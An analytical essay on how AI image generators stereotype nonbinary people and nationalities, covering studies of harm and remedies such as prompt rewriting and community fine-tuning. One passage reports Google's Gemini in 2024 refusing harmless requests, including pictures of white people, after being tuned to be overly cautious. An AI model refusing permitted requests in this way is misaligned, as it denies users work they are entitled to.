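Flux would suit this test because the version that Vonderhaar and colleagues tested mostly ignored the word "non-binary". If Flux 2 also ignored the word in the original prompts but drew pink hair from the revised ones, the pink hair would almost certainly come from the reviser.

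## What the pictures do to the people they show

Stereotyped pictures could do harm in three ways. The people they depict may feel wronged, viewers may come to believe the stereotype, and people may then treat members of the group worse, for example by turning them down for a job. Interviews and focus groups are good evidence that some people feel wronged, and a few experiments suggest that pictures can shift viewers' beliefs, at least for a while. No published study appears to have tested whether generated pictures lead anyone to treat nonbinary people, or people of a particular nationality, worse.

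Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but writers often move quickly from one to the next. *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, a Science News Explores article for young readers, goes from biased AI pictures to stronger stereotypes to lost opportunities within a few sentences.

### What crowdworkers expected of "a person"

Ghosh and colleagues had crowdworkers sort the 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew for "a person". Of the 147 who took part, 133 finished. Each worker chose 20 pictures and arranged them in a diamond by how close they were to what the worker expected from the prompt. The diamond had eight rows, widening from one place at the top, for the closest picture, to four in the middle, then narrowing to one at the bottom, for the furthest.

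The researchers then compared these rankings with each picture's typicality, meaning its average cosine similarity to the other 49. Four of the five most typical pictures appeared in 31 to 39 diamonds, while the average picture appeared in 53. The other, the third most typical, appeared in 74, but 39 workers put it in the single bottom place. The picture that workers most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality.

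Ghosh and colleagues conclude that what Stable Diffusion draws differs greatly from what users expect. The picture at the bottom is good evidence for this, since 29% of the workers independently chose it as the worst match among their 20. The evidence from the top of the diamond is weaker, because the workers also disagreed with one another. Even the picture that did best in the top two rows took first place only 14 times out of 133. We also can't tell from the rankings why the workers chose as they did, and their reasons could include the lighting as well as the person's gender or skin colour.

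The researchers describe the workers as part of a global user base, but 34 of them were from Mexico and only eight were from all of Asia. Three were nonbinary. A picture can also differ from what someone expects without wronging them, and the interviews are better evidence of whether people were wronged.

### What people said about pictures of their own group

Eight of the 14 interviewees were women, three were men and three were nonbinary. Each looked at two sets of 50 pictures that matched the gender or nationality they had reported. The Egyptian woman, for example, saw the sets for "a person from Egypt" and "a woman from Egypt". They sorted both sets into diamonds, explained their choices, and said whether they saw themselves in the pictures. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the complaints using Dev and colleagues' list of harms.

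Complaints about erasure varied the most. A British woman had expected roughly equal numbers of men and women for "a person from the UK" but saw mostly men. A Bangladeshi woman saw no women at all for "a person from Bangladesh" and asked whether she was looking at the pictures for "man". An Argentinian man noticed that the pictures lacked the Black and brown people he knew from home. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of pictures, and said that Canada had long since stopped being "a country of tall white guys with beards".

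The Bangladeshi woman, who also belongs to an Indigenous community, found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but none looked like her. "We're small but we're there," she said. The Canadian had found an error in how the pictures matched the population, but even a generator that matched it perfectly would often leave out a group as small as the Bangladeshi woman's. She accepted that she was in a minority and was still upset, so a better match might not have satisfied her.

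The complaints about stereotyping mostly concerned historical period and social class. The Egyptian woman said that Stable Diffusion seemed to show Egypt as it was thousands of years ago, and that "Egypt is a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes." The Pakistani and Bangladeshi women saw villagers in nearly every picture. A Chinese woman noticed people in face masks, which she attributed to Covid. The researchers connect the masks with the prejudice behind attacks on Chinese people during the pandemic, but they did not test whether such pictures encourage hostility.

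The angriest reactions came from women whose sets included pictures that the safety filter had blacked out as sexual. The filter blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela". The Venezuelan interviewee was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the sorting task. She later objected to the remaining pictures too, because some of the women were undressed or looked flirtatious. A Mexican woman had only one blacked-out picture but made the same complaint about the rest. Ghosh and colleagues class this as dehumanization.

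The women became angrier when the interviewers explained what the black squares meant and that only a few prompts produced them. Their anger was reasonable, because the information was true. But a user who saw eight black squares with no explanation might have taken them for a technical fault. The interviews show how people react once they understand the pattern, which may differ from how they would react when using the generator alone.

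### "Women-lite"

The pictures of "a person of nonbinary gender" disappointed all three nonbinary interviewees. The British interviewee called the people in them "women-lite" and felt they all looked as if they had been assigned female at birth. The Australian saw feminine faces with masculine features laid on top. The Indian interviewee worried that generators were turning social conventions about gender into code. Ghosh and colleagues class the pictures as disparagement because they present nonbinary people as a lesser version of something else.

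To check the impression, the researchers compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of nonbinary people with its pictures for "woman" and "man". The similarity scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for women and from 0.38 to 0.46 for men. These ranges are far apart, so the finding doesn't depend on a few unusual pictures. Pictures of nonbinary British people scored between 0.60 and 0.77 against one another. By this measure, the pictures of nonbinary people resembled the pictures of women about as much as those of nonbinary British people resembled one another.

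The scores cover the whole picture, not only the face, and they can't confirm the impression about sex assigned at birth. The feminine lean may also be specific to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Nearly all the people Flux drew who looked nonbinary to Vonderhaar and colleagues were masculine-looking figures in feminine clothes, and viewers in Collyer-Hoar and colleagues' study rated generated androgynous people as leaning masculine. The Australian's description fits both patterns better than "women-lite" does, because in each the generator seems to start from a man or a woman and add something from the other.

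### The scores do not prove that the pictures were all alike

Two interviewees complained that the people in their pictures looked nearly identical. The Venezuelan woman said, "They all have the same nose!" The British nonbinary interviewee saw no difference between many of the faces. Ghosh and colleagues say their similarity scores confirm both observations, but they interpret almost the same scores in opposite ways.

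| Set of 50 pictures | Average similarity of each picture to the other 49 | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 0.67–0.83 | Shows variation |
| "Woman from Venezuela" | 0.62–0.79 | Highly similar |
| "Person of nonbinary gender from the UK" | 0.60–0.77 | Highly similar |

If scores of 0.67 to 0.83 indicate variation, lower scores can't prove sameness. The researchers later cite the "person" scores as further evidence that Stable Diffusion makes everyone look alike, which is more consistent but contradicts their first description of those scores. On the scale that Ghosh and Caliskan derived by eye, most scores in all three sets would count as "very similar". Even on that reading, the Venezuelan and nonbinary sets were slightly more varied than the default one, so the scores don't support the idea that Stable Diffusion makes marginalised groups look more uniform than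 others.

The study did not compare its scores with scores for photographs of real people. Passport-style photographs of 50 different Venezuelan women might also score 0.7 against one another, because every picture would show a woman facing the camera. CLIP scores could also fail to reflect what the interviewee noticed. If 50 pictures showed women with the same nose but different clothes, hair and backgrounds, the scores might be fairly low.

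A face-recognition program would be a better test, because it is built to tell individuals apart. Researchers could count how many pairs of generated women it matches as the same person, then do the same with photographs of real women from the same country. Until someone does this, the interviewees' judgment is better evidence than the scores that the generated women look alike.

### Old stereotypes from film and television

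Qadri and colleagues heard similar complaints in their 2023 focus groups on South Asia. Participants wrote prompts, then discussed what the pictures from four generators got right and wrong. Not all of their feedback was negative. Indian landmarks, such as Delhi's Red Fort, came out better than Pakistani and Bangladeshi ones.

Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants felt that the generators treated India as the whole of South Asia, and this was one of the main complaints. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, contained Hindi text. Soldiers in pictures of the country's war of independence wore turbans, and one participant thought they looked more like the Indian army. Pictures of India favoured the upper-caste, Hindu north. A Pakistani participant who expected the markets, frescoes and old woodwork of Peshawar got a picture of a dusty street with a few rickshaws.

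Participants also described how such images affect them. An Indian woman said that people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A Bangladeshi participant had grown up constantly correcting people who called them Indian. Another feared that Bangladeshi children raised abroad would lose track of the difference between the two nationalities. A Pakistani participant worried that without better pictures, "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are".

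These accounts come closest to showing that pictures affect how others treat people, but they concern pictures in films and on television. Participants expected generators to make the problem worse by repeating the same images and making them seem authentic, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### The same kind of stereotype, opposite reactions

People do not always mind a stereotype of their country. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini draw 39 pictures for each of eight countries, showing people, breakfasts, birthday parties and other everyday subjects. A team member from each country rated its pictures, as did outside evaluators from the same culture, 16 in all.

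The Ugandan group classed 60% of its pictures as demeaning. They objected to grass-thatched huts and rural poverty, which appeared even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One Ugandan evaluator feared that the pictures would put tourists off and hurt the economy. The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture of its set but classed none as demeaning. They recognised the idealised Switzerland that their country promotes to attract tourists.

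Kiden and colleagues attribute the contrast to power, because the Swiss felt that their country had more control over its image. A simpler explanation is that the Swiss stereotype is flattering and the Ugandan one is not. The Irish group helps separate these explanations, because its stereotype was unflattering but its country is rich. The group laughed at picture after picture of families holding alcoholic drinks. But Irish people living abroad reacted more negatively than those in Ireland because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced, so a stereotype may hurt most when a person lives among people who believe it.

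The 60% figure is less reliable than it looks. The Ugandans agreed barely more than chance on which pictures were demeaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09). The Nigerian group labeled only 3% of its pictures demeaning, but its men accepted a portrait that its only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. Gemini also tended to produce unusually similar pictures when given similar prompts close together. The researchers suspect it was reusing earlier work, which could have caused one bad picture to be counted several times.

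Across all the groups, the evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and judged about half of those demeaning. Their emotional reactions were only loosely related to either judgment, so counting stereotypes can't replace asking people how they feel about them. The study also shows that complaints like those about Stable Diffusion 2.1 still applied to a widely used commercial product in 2025.

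### Harms that nonbinary and transgender people expect

Ungless and colleagues also asked their 35 survey respondents about harms they could foresee, not harms they had experienced. About 71% described themselves as nonbinary, sometimes along with other terms. All but two could think of a situation in which image generators might have bad consequences for non-cisgender people. On average, they rated the likely severity 3.3 on a scale from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives).

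Most respondents expected harm in marketing (94%), education (91%) and art (86%), but only 37% expected it in architecture and design. When they described specific situations, they mentioned harmful depictions far more often than lost jobs or services. Many feared that the pictures would reinforce prejudice or create new standards of beauty. They mentioned deliberate abuse, such as transphobic propaganda, much more often than accidental harm. This fear is partly about a different problem from unprompted stereotyping, because a generator that never stereotyped anyone unprompted could still produce propaganda on request.

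In the four follow-up interviews, one person feared that misrepresentation could lead to violence in the long run. Another described a lack of representation as a way of driving the community "out of existence". Several felt they couldn't use the generators at all, because getting a usable picture of someone like themselves took more work than it would for a cisgender person. This unequal quality of service harms them now, regardless of what viewers later believe. The interviewees also saw possible benefits, such as making pictures that match a person's inner sense of their gender.

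Most people can imagine a harmful use of almost any technology, so it is easy to answer "yes" to the question about bad consequences. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that their wording could have primed respondents to expect harm, although two respondents rejected the premise. The severity rating is more informative. Its average of 3.3 is moderate, which doesn't suggest that respondents simply exaggerated.

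### What small samples can establish

A sceptic could dismiss much of this evidence because the samples are small and the participants volunteered. The interviewees in the Stable Diffusion study answered an invitation and spoke fluent English. Ungless and colleagues recruited through social media and a group called Queer in AI, paid nobody, and interviewed no transgender women. Qadri and colleagues suspect that their participants were mostly urban and upper class. People who are unhappy with AI pictures are probably more likely to volunteer. Asking participants whether they see themselves in a set of pictures also invites them to notice that they don't.

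The objection is right that three interviews can't show how common the complaints are. All three nonbinary interviewees disliked Stable Diffusion's pictures, but if only 37% of nonbinary users did, three people drawn at random would still all dislike them about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The share who dislike the pictures could therefore be anything from a large minority to everyone. The interviewees were also volunteers, so they may not be typical of nonbinary users.

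The studies also can't show which groups suffer most. Ghosh and colleagues write that marginalised people bear more of the harm, and their paper quotes no complaint from the one American they interviewed, a woman. But one American is too few for a comparison. A survey could test the claim by showing random samples of people in 20 countries pictures of their compatriots and asking everyone the same questions.

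The objection is much weaker against the claim that some people feel wronged. That claim needs only a few sincere accounts, and the studies provide dozens, covering different countries, generators and years. The complaints are also hard to attribute to a general dislike of AI, because the interviewees used Stable Diffusion themselves and complained about particular things, such as face masks or the absence of women, that other people can check in the pictures.

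People's feelings about a picture don't always show whether it wrongs them. Some people will overlook a demeaning picture, as participants in India overlooked stereotypes of Dalits, and others will be offended by a harmless one. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied mistakes in image search, found that men tended to consider it more harmful when software wrongly detected cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women. The researchers suggest that the men saw a threat to their masculinity. If developers removed whatever viewers found most upsetting, they might remove men in make-up, and with them some of the variety that nonbinary people have asked for.

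### Whether pictures change what viewers believe

The best-known experiment is in *Online images amplify gender bias*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, and 423 people completed the task. One group searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched for descriptions of them in news articles, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

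Participants who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were further from zero, by 0.06 on average, than those of either other group. The text and control groups did not differ significantly. For a sense of scale, treat the rating as a balance of men and women:

share of men = (1 + rating) / 2

A shift of 0.06 then corresponds to 3 percentage points. Ratings for some occupations shifted much more. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group, which would correspond to 34% and 19% men. These percentages are only a guide, because participants were rating an association, not estimating a percentage.

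The researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the arts. Right after the searches, the picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group but did not differ significantly from the text group (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are.

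Science News Explores reports on an experiment that used pictures from Google Images, not from an AI generator. It says that people who saw the pictures had stronger biases three days later than before, but the researchers did not measure anyone's bias beforehand, so they could only compare groups. The experiment also did not test nationality or beliefs about nonbinary people. In the larger accompanying analysis of online pictures, the researchers excluded the 2% of judgments in which someone had labelled a face "non-binary".

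In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. In a preregistered experiment, they then showed people sets of AI-generated faces that were either inclusive or not, and measured their beliefs, including how alike they thought Middle Eastern people are. The inclusive faces reduced racial and gender bias, and the others increased it. This is the closest existing test of whether pictures that make a group's members look alike lead viewers to think they are alike, although "Middle Eastern" is not a nationality and the study covered only men and women.

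Telling participants that the faces were AI-generated made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because ten generated pictures of plumbers are evidence only about the generator, whereas a Google search for pictures of plumbers gives some evidence, however distorted, about who works as a plumber. If viewers update their beliefs equally in both cases, they are treating invented people as a sample of real ones.

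Wang and colleagues found less worrying effects. They randomly assigned people to see mock search results containing different kinds of mistakes, such as software wrongly detecting an oven in a picture of a woman. Mistakes that reinforced a stereotype made participants, especially women, feel worse than neutral mistakes did. But the mistakes caused almost no immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards women.

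The results are compatible if the type of picture matters. A page of male plumbers seems to show who plumbers are, whereas a missing oven is an obvious mistake that shows nothing about women. Generated portraits are more like the plumber pictures, since a picture of a nonbinary person with purple hair contains no visible error. Viewers may also be easier to influence when they know little about a group. Most Americans have met several nurses, but few have met anyone from Papua New Guinea. But someone with no opinion about the country might forget the picture within a day.

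### Whether anyone is treated worse

There is at best indirect evidence that generated pictures affect how people treat one another. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect on behaviour. Guilbeault and colleagues chose their implicit test partly because earlier work had linked its scores to people's decisions, but they did not observe any decisions. The Ugandan evaluator's worry about tourism is an untested economic prediction.

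The argument for concern depends on scale. People generate billions of images a week, so a tiny effect per picture could add up to a large one. But the effects might not accumulate. A viewer who already thinks of Mexicans in sombreros may learn nothing from the hundredth example. People also see photographs, films and real neighbours, and many generated pictures are seen only by the person who asked for them. Scale is a good reason to run the experiments, but without their results we don't know whether the total effect is large.

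An experiment could ask several hundred people to choose an illustration for a news story about nonbinary people. One group would choose from stereotyped pictures made by a current generator, another from varied generated pictures, and a third from pictures of buildings. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone how many nonbinary people in 100 have brightly coloured hair. They would also show photographs of nonbinary volunteers and ask how surprised participants would be to learn each person's gender. If the group that saw stereotyped pictures gave higher estimates and was more surprised to learn that people with ordinary hair were nonbinary, the pictures would have given them a false idea of how nonbinary people look. A fourth group should choose from ordinary stock photographs, to show whether generators do more harm than the pictures people already use. The same design would work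 for pictures of Egyptians in headcloths.

Testing how people treat others requires actual choices and a much larger sample. People who hire staff could look at one set of pictures or another, then choose which invented applicants to interview, including some applicants who give their pronouns as "they/them". If 20% of those applicants normally get an interview, detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 decisions in each group by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a fall to 18% would take about 6,000. A study with a few dozen participants that found no effect would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

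The disagreement about tourism would be easier to settle, because a travel website could randomly show visitors generated pictures of Kampala with either thatched huts or its real streets and office towers, and count how many in each group then look at flights and hotels. It could do the same for Switzerland with and without the chalets.

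## Remedies that have been tried

Developers and researchers have tried to improve pictures of people by changing the prompt before the image model receives it, retraining the model, or leaving the correction to the user. These remedies are hard to rank because their makers tested them on different generators with different measures, and no published study appears to have compared them on the same prompts. Hardly any of the tests included prompts for nonbinary people.

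### DALL-E 2 in 2022

OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to vary the race and gender of people when the prompt did not specify them. It made the change "at the system level", meaning in the service around the image model. In an internal evaluation after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

OpenAI gave no percentages with this figure. If it compares two shares, the first can't have been higher than about 8%, since 12 times a larger share would exceed 100%. The second is much less certain, because it would be 12% if the first was 1% and 96% if the first was 8%.

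The rule fits the designed-variety view, but it did little for prompts that name an identity. "A nonbinary firefighter" specifies a gender, so it may not have triggered the rule. "A firefighter from Mexico" specifies neither race nor gender, but varying the firefighters' ethnicity would not remove a stereotypical sombrero. OpenAI's efforts to diversify ethnicity had no visible effect in one example from Ungless and colleagues, in which DALL-E 2 showed only white transgender women.

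### Gemini in February 2024

Google's version of the same idea failed publicly. In early February 2024, the company added an image generator, built on its Imagen 2 model, to the Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. They also complained that Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, as Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people.

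Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, which explains the soldiers. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which explains at least some of the refusals.

He also writes in his post that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get exactly that, without added variety. This combines two of the views, with designed variety for open prompts and realism for specific ones.

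It can be hard to decide which prompts are specific. "German soldiers in 1943" and "people walking dogs" are easy to classify. "A couple at a village festival in Japan" is harder, because almost everyone there would be Japanese but a foreign spouse would not be an error. The standard helps even less with "a nonbinary person", because there is no agreed look that would make a picture accurate.

Google began allowing pictures of people again in late August 2024, starting with paying users and a newer model, Imagen 3. Later evidence suggests that it did not simply bring back the old tuning. In Balestri's January 2026 test, the software classified nobody in Gemini's pictures as Black or Asian, which is the reverse of the complaint two years earlier. That test used only short, neutral prompts, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

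Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, concluded that attempts to fix bias had backfired, producing either too little diversity or diversity where it was inappropriate. They doubted that changing prompts would be enough and raised the possibility of addressing the training data directly instead.

### What OpenAI and Google report about depicting people

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the most detailed fairness tests from either company. It covers the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI gave this generator and DALL-E 3 vague prompts, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and repeated each one 20 times. Software then classified the people in the pictures. The table shows the results for prompts about one person.

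| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People classified as male | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| People classified as Black | 0% | 19% |
| People classified as East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| People classified as Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

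OpenAI concludes that the newer generator is less biased on all its metrics. The people it drew were more varied overall, but the share who were East Asian fell by more than two-thirds. Neither generator drew anyone whom the software classified as Southeast Asian or as having very dark skin.

The result for gender is also weaker than it looks, because a prompt counted as varied if even one of its 20 pictures differed from the rest in gender. A generator that drew women only 10% of the time would pass this test on 88% of prompts (1 − 0.9^20). The newer generator still failed on 54% of its prompts.

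OpenAI also measured balance with Shannon entropy, which for two categories is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of men. The score is 0 if everyone is the same gender and 1 if the split is equal. A share of 79% men would give 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it calculated the score for each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, many prompts produced almost only men or almost only women, and pooling them made the generator look more balanced. Someone who asked for a doctor several times would have seen much less variety than the overall share of women suggests.

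OpenAI's tests sorted gender into male and female, so they did not count nonbinary people. The addendum reports no test of how the generator responded to prompts containing the word "nonbinary".

Another test looked for the kind of mistake Gemini had made. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI expected the people's demographics not to vary. The pictures matched this expectation 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. The second prompt asks for a stereotype, so the test checks whether the generator changes the person's race, not whether it stereotypes Indians unprompted.

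OpenAI said it did not assume there was a single correct balance. It aimed eventually to tailor pictures from vague prompts to the user's location, so that someone in Cairo who asked for a doctor might see an Egyptian one. This would shift its images from worldwide variety towards local realism, which could make the doctors look more familiar to most users, but a nonbinary person in Cairo might still never see anyone like themselves.

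OpenAI's later documents report no comparable tests. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers attempts to produce prohibited pictures, the detection of those pictures, biological risks and watermarks. The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has separate results for sexual, hateful, violent and political content, among other categories. The "hate" category is the closest to this subject, but its prompts are written to elicit prohibited pictures, so putting a sombrero on every Mexican would not count as a failure. OpenAI may still test how its generators depict people, but these cards don't show whether the results have improved since March 2025.

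Google's published information is less specific. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialised teams independent of the developers evaluated content safety and "representation", a term that could cover anything from counts of men and women to stereotypes of nationalities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* gives Nano Banana 2 higher scores than the original Nano Banana for overall preference, visual quality and the accuracy of infographics. None of these scores measures how fairly the model depicts people, and raters may prefer a stereotyped picture if it shows what they expected.

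### Seven options put to non-cisgender people

Ungless and colleagues asked 35 people from the groups depicted to rate their satisfaction with each of seven policies, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied), with 4 as neutral.

| Policy for prompts that name a non-cisgender identity | Average rating | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 | 7 |
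| Change nothing | 3.5 | 3 |
| Follow the prompt, but warn that the picture might offend | 3.0 | 2 |
| Ignore the identity word, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 | 1 |
| Ignore the identity word and explain why | 2.7 | 1 |
| Ignore all gender words | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ignore the identity word | 2.0 | 1 |

Only the first policy, more training data, scored above neutral. Changing nothing came second, ahead of all five quick fixes, even though the respondents had just been asked about the harm these generators could do. With so few respondents, differences of a few tenths mean little, but more training data led by a wide margin.

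The written comments help explain the low scores. Respondents thought ignoring identity words would erase people and make the generator less useful. One added that developers would struggle to keep up with queer slang and words that have several meanings. Ignoring "man" and "woman" too would at least treat everyone alike, but some feared the generator would then draw only one gender.

Respondents disagreed about the flag or pin. A few saw potential in it because the generator would no longer have to show someone's identity through their looks, which is close to the no-single-picture view. Others called it a "cop out" or worried that labelling queer people would stigmatise them. But some respondents, when proposing their own solutions, wanted users to be able to add pins and symbols themselves. Respondents may therefore have objected less to the pin than to a generator that adds one to every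 nonbinary person without asking.

More training data was popular because it was the only option that would improve the generator's ability to draw non-cisgender people. But respondents feared that a labelled dataset would be misused and doubted that anyone could make it representative. Some expected a poor one to reinforce stereotypes.

The respondents may have preferred solutions involving training data partly because they all knew something about AI, and many blamed the data for the harms they described. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that such people may favour solutions that seem technically realistic. The respondents also rated one-sentence descriptions rather than pictures. They might have changed their minds about training data if they had seen portraits from a retrained model and disliked them.

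### Rewriting prompts to remove stereotypes

The language model that adds pyramids to a prompt about Egypt can also follow instructions to leave them out. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested this on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. They wrote 100 short prompts: 34 named a nationality or similar group, 33 named an occupation and 33 used an adjective, such as "a beautiful person". Each generator made four pictures per prompt, for a total of 1,200 across the three.

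The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can examine pictures, answer a list of yes-or-no questions about stereotypes in the pictures. The list for nationalities had 12 questions, covering clothing, props, skin tone, food, wealth and so on. The score is the share of questions answered "yes":

Social Stereotype Index = number of stereotypes found / number of questions

Next, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to reduce stereotypes while keeping its meaning. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi in a city, reflecting the country's diversity and modernity. The researchers then generated and scored new pictures from the rewritten prompts.

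| Type of prompt | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

For nationalities, the number of stereotypes fell from about four in 12 questions to fewer than two. Stereotypes about clothing, lifestyle and props fell the most. The main person in the picture often changed less than the setting. The prompt "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of alone in a room. "A dietitian" still produced only women, and "a furious person" only men.

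The new pictures also lost some of their connection to the place. They tended to show cities, offices and social events, often with several people instead of one. The score does not measure this loss. A generator that showed people of every nationality in the same suit and the same office could score close to zero, even though it would have replaced national stereotypes with a corporate one and a Bangladeshi viewer might recognise nothing of Bangladesh in its pictures.

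GPT-4o helped the researchers write the list of questions, rewrote the prompts and marked the results, so it may have steered the pictures towards whatever it does not count as a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked its answers for 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of them. For the rewritten nationality prompts, they disagreed with about 13% of its answers, nearly as many as the 14% in which it found a stereotype. Such errors can't easily explain the fall from 0.36, but they make the exact amount of stereotyping that remained uncertain.

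Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, who each made nine quick comparisons between pictures from the original and rewritten prompts. Of the 153 choices, 72 favoured the rewritten version, 66 favoured the original and 15 were undecided. The difference of six could easily be chance, so participants showed no clear preference for the rewritten version, even though it greatly reduced measured stereotypes.

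The interviews suggest this was because participants often had stereotyped expectations, which stereotyped pictures often matched better. Before seeing any pictures, one participant imagined a French person among narrow streets and small cafes, perhaps with the Eiffel Tower behind. Another, unsure what Bangladeshis look like, based their guess on Indian friends and expected dark skin and a beard. But expectations could change. One participant who had accepted light-skinned, Western-looking women as "beautiful" preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

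Prompt rewriting is inexpensive and works on closed models because it doesn't need access to their weights. It suits the designed-variety view best. On the realism view, its success depends on whether images are compared with reality or with users' expectations, because a Bangladeshi office worker is realistic but many users expected someone else. The study doesn't show whether the results would satisfy the community view, because participants were not asked how well pictures of their own country represented it. The study also included no nonbinary prompts. An instruction to remove stereotypes from "a nonbinary person" could produce a wider range of people, or it could leave the word "nonbinary" with no visible effect.

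### Retraining on pictures that a community chose

Changing the training data can create bias as well as reduce it. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI developed a way to correct this during training. In 2025, it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training for GPT-4o image generation.

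Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of pictures, makes it possible for a community to supply the examples. *SCoFT*, a 2024 study by Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, tried this with Stable Diffusion. The name stands for "self-contrastive fine-tuning", and the method works in four steps:

1. People who know a culture collect pictures that they think represent it well, with captions.
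2. The original generator draws its own pictures from those captions. These serve as examples of what to avoid.
3. Further training moves the generator's pictures closer to the community's choices and away from its own earlier attempts.
4. People from the culture compare the results with the original generator's pictures.

The third step needs a number for the training to reduce. In simplified form, it is:

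loss = max(0, distance to the chosen picture − distance to the old picture + margin)

If the margin is 0.1 and a new picture is 0.6 from the community's chosen picture but only 0.2 from the old one, the loss is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so training continues to change the model. If the distances become 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is −0.2 and the loss is zero. The new picture is now closer to the chosen picture than to the old one by more than the margin, without having to copy the chosen picture.

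In a study with 51 participants from five countries, *SCoFT* found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the community's pictures made its results more culturally relevant and less stereotyped. Training it to contrast these pictures with the original model's improved the results further. *SCoFT* is one of the few remedies whose results have been judged by people from the countries shown. It fits the community view well, although the people who choose the pictures still decide which parts of a country the generator learns.

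The same steps could work for nonbinary people, with two complications. First, the model would need a collection of pictures labelled "nonbinary", which is what some of the survey's respondents feared. Consenting adults could supply the pictures, but people who can't safely be open about their gender would be missing. Second, if the old pictures mostly show pink hair, training the generator on the contrast between old and new could push it away from pink hair altogether. Some nonbinary people do have pink hair, so the community's set should include some of them.

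In their study of exoticism, Ghosh and colleagues deliberately did not recommend collecting more data from Indigenous people. They called better data a "band aid" and noted that governments and researchers have long harmed marginalised people through data collection. Their objection is compatible with the survey result if the community controls the collection and can withdraw its data. But withdrawing a picture doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and once an open model is released, other people can keep copies of the model.

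### Kalaido, a generator built in India

Ghosh and colleagues prefer generators built for one region and trained on local data labelled by local people. Their example is Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator that accepts prompts in English and 17 Indian languages. They show six of its pictures: Indian men at home and hiking, and Indian women cooking, on a flight and playing football. They judge none of the six to be exoticised.

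The six Kalaido pictures are encouraging but very weak evidence. The researchers calculated similarity scores for Stable Diffusion but not for Kalaido. Even if they picked the six pictures at random, a generator that stereotyped 39% of its pictures would produce six in a row without the stereotype about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). If they picked the best six, the pictures show only that Kalaido can avoid the stereotype.

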